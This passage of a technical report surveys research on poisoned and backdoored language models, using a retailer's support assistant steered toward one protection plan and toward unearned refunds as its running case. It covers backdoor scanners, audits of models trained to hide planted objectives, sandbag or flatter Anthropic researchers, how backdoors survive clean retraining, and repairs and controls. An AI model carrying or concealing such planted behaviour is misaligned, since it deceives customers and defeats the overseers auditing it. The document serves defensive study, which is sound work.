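| Two poisoned models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | not tested |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That sample is so small that the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. In two of the five missed cases, the trigger never reached the candidate list. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted reply above the trigger.

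Testers often don't need the exact trigger, because part of it can set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor.

### Where the scanner falls short

Half of the examples used to plant these backdoors were poisoned, compared with 2% of the retailer's. A model probably memorises 1,300 poisoned examples out of 2,600 much more readily than 200 out of 10,000, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test low poisoning rates. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in one of their own backdoored models. They had trained these models with about 5% poisoned data and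 used themes or situations as triggers instead of fixed phrases.

The scanner is therefore unlikely to find the retailer's steering. The trigger is a topic, so there is no fixed string to recover, and because the recommendations vary, they don't make the answers to unrelated questions alike. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises detection methods more generally for relying on explicit, narrow triggers and failing on planted misinformation. A false claim about what a plan covers would be an example of such misinformation.

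The standard final test could miss even a fixed phrase that triggers a refund, because the phrase might not affect the answer to a question about the capital of France. The retailer would have to use refund requests instead and count how many the assistant grants. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the final step so that users can change the scoring this way, but they did not test refunds.

The scanner is most useful for a base model that someone else has fine-tuned. If the retailer holds the training file, it can search the file for recurring phrases without relying on what the model has memorised. If it can reach the model only through a supplier's service, it can't run the scanner. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes a test that requires neither access to the weights nor knowledge of the trigger. The tester feeds the model's outputs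 back to it as inputs.

### Looking for the difference inside the models

Other recent methods compare the fine-tuned model with its base model internally. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests three types. One compares the weights, another the activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text), and the third the next-token probabilities. Each produces a ranked list of tokens that fine-tuning appears to have made more important. If someone had trained the model to talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

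Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in versions of Qwen3.5-4B, with triggers ranging from a rare string to the topic of a prompt. Their best method, which compares weights, put a word that named the planted behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. An earlier method, *Diff Mining* (2026), looks for tokens that become more likely even on unrelated text. It did as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors, but failed on models that an attacker had trained to hide them. Comparing weights still worked on most of those models. It failed against a different form of concealment, where the other two types of method could still detect the backdoors.

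An auditor who doesn't know the planted behaviour still has to interpret the list, but the retailer can look up the names of its own plans. All of them will probably have moved up, since unmanipulated conversations mention them too, so the retailer should check whether one rose much more than the others. A name that the model splits into several tokens will be harder to find.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to search for the trigger itself by comparing a suspect model's weight changes with those of clean fine-tuned models. The method often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first out of tens of thousands. An attacker who controls the training and knows the method can defeat it. This weakness matters more for models that the retailer gets from outside, because a contractor who only supplies conversations does not control the training.

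Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The clean model doesn't have to be the suspect model's exact base model. The ordinary prompts presumably don't include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the planted behaviour. The researchers then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. These include prompts related to the trigger, so a tester doesn't have to guess it exactly.

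They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant groups were near the top. For their four backdoors triggered by a theme or situation, the rankings scored 0.62 to 0.78, compared with 0.18 to 0.31 for a random order. The researchers had manually added a few groups related to the triggers, which makes the test easier than a search with no clues. The retailer would have to leave questions about plans out of the ordinary prompts, or the copy would learn the steering too.

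*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also reports detectable traces of fine-tuning in models that researchers had trained for one narrow purpose. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a method that identified the planted change in all ten such test models. But a support dataset covers many subjects, so 200 steered conversations may leave a much fainter trace among thousands of legitimate changes.

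### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers have also tested whether investigators can discover a planted objective when they don't know what it is. In a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model that had been trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that objective. Three teams discovered the objective. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests, but chatting with the models was not enough to identify them.

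People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, self-promotion and a secret political loyalty. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Half the models learned from chats that showed the behaviour, and the other half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour.

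The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that examined the model's internals generally helped less.

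Allowing ten guesses inflates these rates. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model. The models trained on chats are the most similar to a support assistant, and they were harder to audit. For those with the stronger training against admitting their behaviour, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points above ordinary chat.

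Ordinary chat reliably revealed self-promotion, the planted behaviour most like favouring a product. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, and ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against admitting their behaviour. The same approach could help the retailer find an offer planted for a particular group of customers.

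The models often revealed their behaviour when asked, before they were trained not to. A contractor who only wants to steer recommendations may not think to prevent this, so it is worth asking the assistant whether it favours any plan, although a denial is weak evidence that it doesn't. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes extra training that enables a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

Access to the training data made a large difference in Egler and colleagues' audits. The table shows the share of attacks their auditor caught with different tools.

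| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

With the data, the auditor could spot a trigger or learn a cipher and then repeat the benchmark using it. The 56.2% result depends heavily on a single audit, because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models and a 1% false-alarm rate therefore means one audit. If the retailer accepted no false alarms, the auditor with all tools would catch only 6.2%.

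A second auditor that reviewed ten separate audits caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. The audits used only the training data and questions to both models.

Egler and colleagues warn that their auditor may miss clean-label examples and triggers that depend on meaning, and the retailer's steered conversations have both. Their auditor also looked for harmful answers, and a recommendation for a real protection plan isn't harmful in that sense. A retailer using such an auditor should give it the price list, the plan terms and the rules for matching plans to customers, so that it can recognise a bad recommendation.

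## Repairing a poisoned model and limiting the harm

Once tests point to poisoning, the retailer can no longer trust the assistant. The quickest response is to restore the last version that passed the same tests, or to send questions about plans and refunds to human staff. Either option gives the retailer time to make a lasting repair. The possible repairs differ greatly in how much of the poisoning they leave in the model.

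### Starting again from a trusted base model

The most reliable repair is to discard the poisoned weights and fine-tune the original base model again on cleaned data. The new model never trains on the examples the retailer removed, so they cannot affect its weights. If the retailer used LoRA, it only has to delete the added weights, called an adapter, to get the base model back.

The cleaned file may still contain poisoned examples that the screening missed. The base model may also have its own backdoor.

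The retailer also has to leave the poisoned assistant's own chats out of the retraining data. Suppose that for twelve weeks the assistant answered 400 questions a week about plans and recommended the favoured plan in 78% of its answers, the rate that the simple loss formula predicted. The chat log would contain about 3,700 new conversations recommending that plan, compared with the 200 planted ones. Retraining on this log would bring the steering back even if the retailer had removed all 200. For the same reason, the new version should not start from last quarter's weights.

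Staff time probably costs more than computing. Fine-tuning a small model can cost less than a dollar, as it did in *AutoBackdoor*, but rereading 300 conversations about plans at three minutes each takes 15 hours.

### Training further on clean data

A company without a trusted base model may try to train the planted behaviour away. This should work fairly well against the retailer's steering, because honest conversations about plans directly contradict it. In the earlier rough log-odds calculation, each honest example lowers z by about sq. With the same illustrative step size of 0.1, about 115 conversations that recommend other plans would cut the steering from two thirds to 10%. The real number could be very different, and training on such a narrow set might damage the assistant's other answers.

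Hidden triggers are harder to train away, because clean data doesn't contain them. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when a trigger was present, and the behaviour persisted through safety training.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a backdoor weakened during clean training in three coding models. The backdoor made the models upload a file of credentials, and it initially worked in all 100 tests with the trigger. After 3,000 training steps on recordings of honest work, it worked in 8% of tests on the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% on the 7-billion one and 7% on the 30-billion one. Reinforcement learning then changed these rates by at most one percentage point.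 The success rate rose and fell during the clean training, so one low result partway through is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

Those figures are for an ordinary backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7-billion-parameter model in advance to withstand further training, the backdoor still worked in 74% of tests after the same clean fine-tuning.

Researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo studied a backdoor that switches on when the input passes a certain length, with no trigger words needed. A long support chat can pass that length by accident. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. The article recommends asking equivalent questions at different input lengths, which would be sensible to add to the retailer's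 tests after any repair.

### What a survival rate of 92.7% means

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the highest figure. Researchers at Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic planted a malicious command during pretraining. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preference data and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

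These are not the chances that one request will set off the command. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the command appeared in any of the 32 answers. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the command in one run, then

$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.08$$

At the other extreme, the model could produce the command every time on 92.7% of the prompts and never on the rest, which would make the single-run rate 92.7% too. The headline figure therefore fits any average single-run rate between about 8% and 93%, and it could stay the same even if clean training greatly lowered that rate.

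The researchers count this way because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. The same reasoning applies to a support assistant. At 8% per chat, a customer who knew the trigger would have a better than even chance of getting at least one unearned refund in nine chats. But the retailer needs the single-run rate to estimate how often an innocent customer would set off the behaviour.

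### Why the studies disagree

The table puts the results side by side.

| Backdoor | Later clean training | Tests in which it still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Credential upload, 30B model (Zhan and colleagues) | 3,000 steps on software tasks | 7% |
| Credential upload, 7B model (Zhan and colleagues) | The same | 20% |
| The same, prepared to last | The same | 74% |
| Trigger based on input length (Help Net Security) | An unrelated task | About 40% |
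| Customer data leak (Boisvert and colleagues) | Up to 5,000 tool-use examples | Over 90% |
| Malicious command from pretraining, 4B model (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) | Fine-tuning, preference data and reinforcement learning | 92.7%, counting any hit in 32 runs |

Part of the disagreement comes from how successes are counted. If a backdoor has a 7% chance of working in each run, it will work at least once in 32 runs about 90% of the time. The first and last rows of the table could therefore describe backdoors of similar strength.

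The clean training also differed in force. Boisvert and colleagues' was fairly gentle, so a high survival rate is not surprising.

How the attacker planted the behaviour also matters. When the poisoned documents were written differently, the pretraining backdoor fell from 92.7% to 3.2% on the same measure. The retailer usually can't know how an attacker planted a backdoor, so it can't tell how much clean training would be enough. This is the strongest reason to return to a trusted base model whenever there is one.

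### Disabling a trigger nobody has found

In *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a November 2026 report on the Russian security site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) described three new ways to disable hidden triggers. One needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model, which would suit a retailer whose supplier has delivered a suspect model. Li and Kim (2026) compare this method to vaccination in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*.

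They make six copies of the suspect model and deliberately plant a different backdoor in each. Each copy has a twin trained on the same clean data without the backdoor. Subtracting the twin's weights from the copy's leaves the change Δ that the planted backdoor caused, and any backdoor already in the suspect model largely cancels out. They then score every channel j, a small group of weights, over the N = 6 pairs:

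$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\}$$

The first term is large if planting backdoors changes the channel a lot, and the second is large if different backdoors change it in the same direction. Li and Kim reset the channels with the highest scores, which were 3% of those they examined in the smaller Llama-2 model and 8% in the larger one. Finally, they train the model on about 200 clean examples to restore its fluency. The table shows the average attack success rate over five kinds of attack.

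| Model and planted behaviour | No repair | 200 clean examples alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, slanted tone | 28% | 30% | 2% |
| Llama-2 13B, slanted tone | 52% | 52% | 3% |
| Llama-2 7B, refusals | 82% | 83% | 7% |
| Llama-2 13B, refusals | 85% | 88% | 26% |

A short round of clean training did little, as the middle column shows. The full method did much better, though it left about a quarter of the refusals in the larger model. The smaller model scored 6.3 out of 10 on a test of conversation quality before poisoning, 3.5 after it and 5.7 after the repair.

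The results support the idea that all backdoors share a signature less strongly than they appear to. When Li and Kim ranked channels only by the size of the change, the attack rate fell to 10.3%, compared with 10.7% when they used the full score. The models also date from 2023, and in the paper's own example the trigger makes the model insult the user. Li and Kim did not test a backdoor with a different target, such as a quiet preference for one protection plan.

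The other two methods in Antipov's report apply in narrower circumstances. One removes suspicious directions from a LoRA adapter, and reduced attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%. The other steers planted behaviour during training into a separate block of the model, which the company switches off before release. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also repairs adapters. It realigns them with a base model that the company trusts, which takes less than 20 seconds.

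A repaired adapter may still contain traces of the backdoor. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) edited weights to cut a planted behaviour's success rate from 60.4% to zero. They then trained repaired adapters on just five poisoned examples. After one pass, the behaviour returned in 92% to 100% of tests for most of the methods they tried, including LoRA-Patch and the adapter method in Antipov's report.

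This result is less serious than it sounds, because the leftover traces gave the attacker a head start of only one training pass. A clean base model given the same five examples showed no effect after one pass but reached 100% after two. Most of these tests used a model with only 500 million parameters. Still, a retailer that edits the weights and then retrains each quarter on imperfectly screened chats could undo its own repair.

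Two other approaches are less developed. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that removing one deliberately planted backdoor can suppress others, but warns that attackers could design backdoors to escape this. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activations in a chosen direction. When they didn't know the trigger, this worked no better than pushing in a random direction.

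### Restricting how much fine-tuning can change

A company can also limit in advance how much any example, clean or poisoned, can alter the model. LoRA replaces the change to a large grid of weights with the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of that total. Developers hope these are enough for the model to learn the company's style but too few for it to learn the link between a trigger and a planted response.

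Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports tests of this defence at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Low-rank training (LoRA) made clean-label attacks on text classifiers substantially less successful while mostly preserving accuracy on clean text. The attacks became more successful again at higher ranks. Zhao Shuai, the study's first author, says that the right rank depends on the task and that LoRA's role as a general defence "remains limited in practice".

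The evidence that LoRA limits poisoning is weaker for models that write answers. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, using LoRA instead of full training lowered the share of negative answers about Joe Biden only from 44.5% to 33%. A rank of 8 was enough to hold a working backdoor in the adapters that Fu and Gao repaired. A retailer may have good reasons to use LoRA, such as cost and the ease of deleting an adapter, but it should screen its training data just as carefully.

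The same restriction makes LoRA a poor tool for cleaning a poisoned model. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen found that clean fine-tuning with LoRA was notably ineffective at removing a backdoor from a poisoned base model. They attribute this largely to LoRA's updates being weak compared with the original weights.

### Correcting the assistant through its prompt

Changing the system prompt takes minutes and requires no training. When Yan and colleagues instructed their poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer accurately and without bias, its share of negative answers about Biden fell from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% for the unpoisoned model. The instruction removed about 60% of the increase caused by the poisoning.

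The retailer could make the prompt more specific by including its rules for matching plans to customers. This might work better because it tells the model what to recommend instead of asking it to be fair in general, but it needs testing with the same questions as before. A prompt is a reasonable stopgap while the retailer cleans its data. It is a weak defense against a hidden tool call, since the training that planted the call may override the instruction.

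| Repair | Cost | Best evidence | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a trusted base model on cleaned data | A training run and many hours of review | Models trained on well-filtered data behaved much like clean ones | Missed examples, or a backdoor in the base model |
| Train further on clean data | A training run | Attack success fell from 100% to between 7% and 20% in coding models | Hidden triggers, sometimes almost at full strength |
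| Reset suspect weights | Twelve short training runs, then the repair | Slanted tone fell from 28% to 2% in a 2023 model | Traces that later poison can revive |
| Fine-tune at low rank | No extra training run | Clean-label attacks on text classifiers weakened | Most of the steering, in models that write answers |
| Correct the prompt | Minutes | Negative answers fell from 29% to 12% | Two fifths of the added bias |

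### Why a wrong answer can cost the company money

No repair guarantees that the assistant will never again promise something it shouldn't, and a customer may be able to hold the company to such a promise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot told a man asking about bereavement fares that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

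Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told the customer. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also rejected the argument that the customer could have found the correct policy on another page that the chatbot had linked to. The airline had to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

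The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care over a statement and the customer was harmed by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Nobody claimed that poisoned data had caused the error, but the reasoning would apply just as well if it had, since a customer who relies on a false refund period does not know or care how the assistant learned it. Someone who planted a false offer could hardly claim to have relied on it in good faith.

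### Checking offers and capping refunds

The software that looked for unapproved offers in the training file can also check each reply before the customer sees it. It must compare every offer with the customer's order as well as the price list and refund rules, because "you can return it within 30 days" matches the refund rules but is false for a dishwasher delivered 45 days ago. If anything doesn't match, the software holds the reply for an employee.

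Vague promises will still get past this check. In a stricter design, the model picks an approved offer from a list instead of writing its own, the software confirms that the customer qualifies, and the customer sees wording that the company wrote in advance.

Checks on actions don't require knowing the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* makes this argument for command-line agents, which must eventually issue the harmful command whatever set it off. Payment software can likewise look up the delivery date itself and refuse any late refund, whatever reason the assistant gives.

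The retailer needs to limit the total refunds each customer can receive and the total paid automatically each day, as well as the size of each refund. With only a $50 limit per refund, someone who knows a working trigger can collect $1,600 in 32 chats. If the daily limit is $2,000 and nobody checks the accounts for three days, automatic refunds can cost at most $6,000, including some that customers were owed.

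A person should review requests above a ceiling. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends human approval for high-impact tool calls, which for the retailer would include large refunds and changes to the account that receives the money. The approver should see the order record and the customer's own messages, not just the assistant's summary, because a poisoned model can leave out important details. Approval works only if there are few enough requests for people to read, so software should settle any that it can decide from a date or a price.

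### An alarm for recommendation rates

Steering doesn't violate any price rule, so the retailer has to look for it across many conversations. Each week it can count how often the assistant recommends each plan when customers ask about plans, and compare the result with the normal rate. The normal rate must come from a version that the retailer has tested and approved, because steering would look normal if the assistant was already poisoned when the rate was measured.

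Suppose the approved assistant recommends the favoured plan in 33% of answers and gets 400 questions about plans a week. The expected count is 132, and chance alone makes it vary with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.33 \times 0.67} \approx 9.4$$

An alarm set three standard deviations above the expected count goes off at 161 recommendations, or about 40% of answers. For one plan, a false alarm would occur in roughly one week in 700. If the retailer watched 20 products with similar figures, it should expect a false alarm about every eight or nine months, which is rare enough to investigate each alarm properly.

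| True recommendation rate | Chance of an alarm in one week | Chance of an alarm on a four-week total |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 19% | 89% |
| 43% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| 78% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The last column applies the same rule to 1,600 questions, where the alarm goes off at 585 recommendations, or about 37%. The weekly count catches strong steering quickly and the four-week count catches weaker steering, so it makes sense to run both.

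The calculation assumes that the mix of customers stays the same from week to week. A new price list or a holiday sale can change which plan suits most people, and the counts will then vary more than the formula allows. The retailer can raise the threshold based on how much the counts varied in past weeks. When an alarm goes off, the retailer should first check for such a cause and then apply its own matching rules to that week's customers. If the rules match 34% of them to the plan but the assistant recommended it to 43%, the mix of customers does not explain the difference.

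This kind of alarm can't detect a hidden phrase that only ten people use in a week, so the retailer has to rely on its refund limits and on regular searches of its accounts for refunds that broke its rules.
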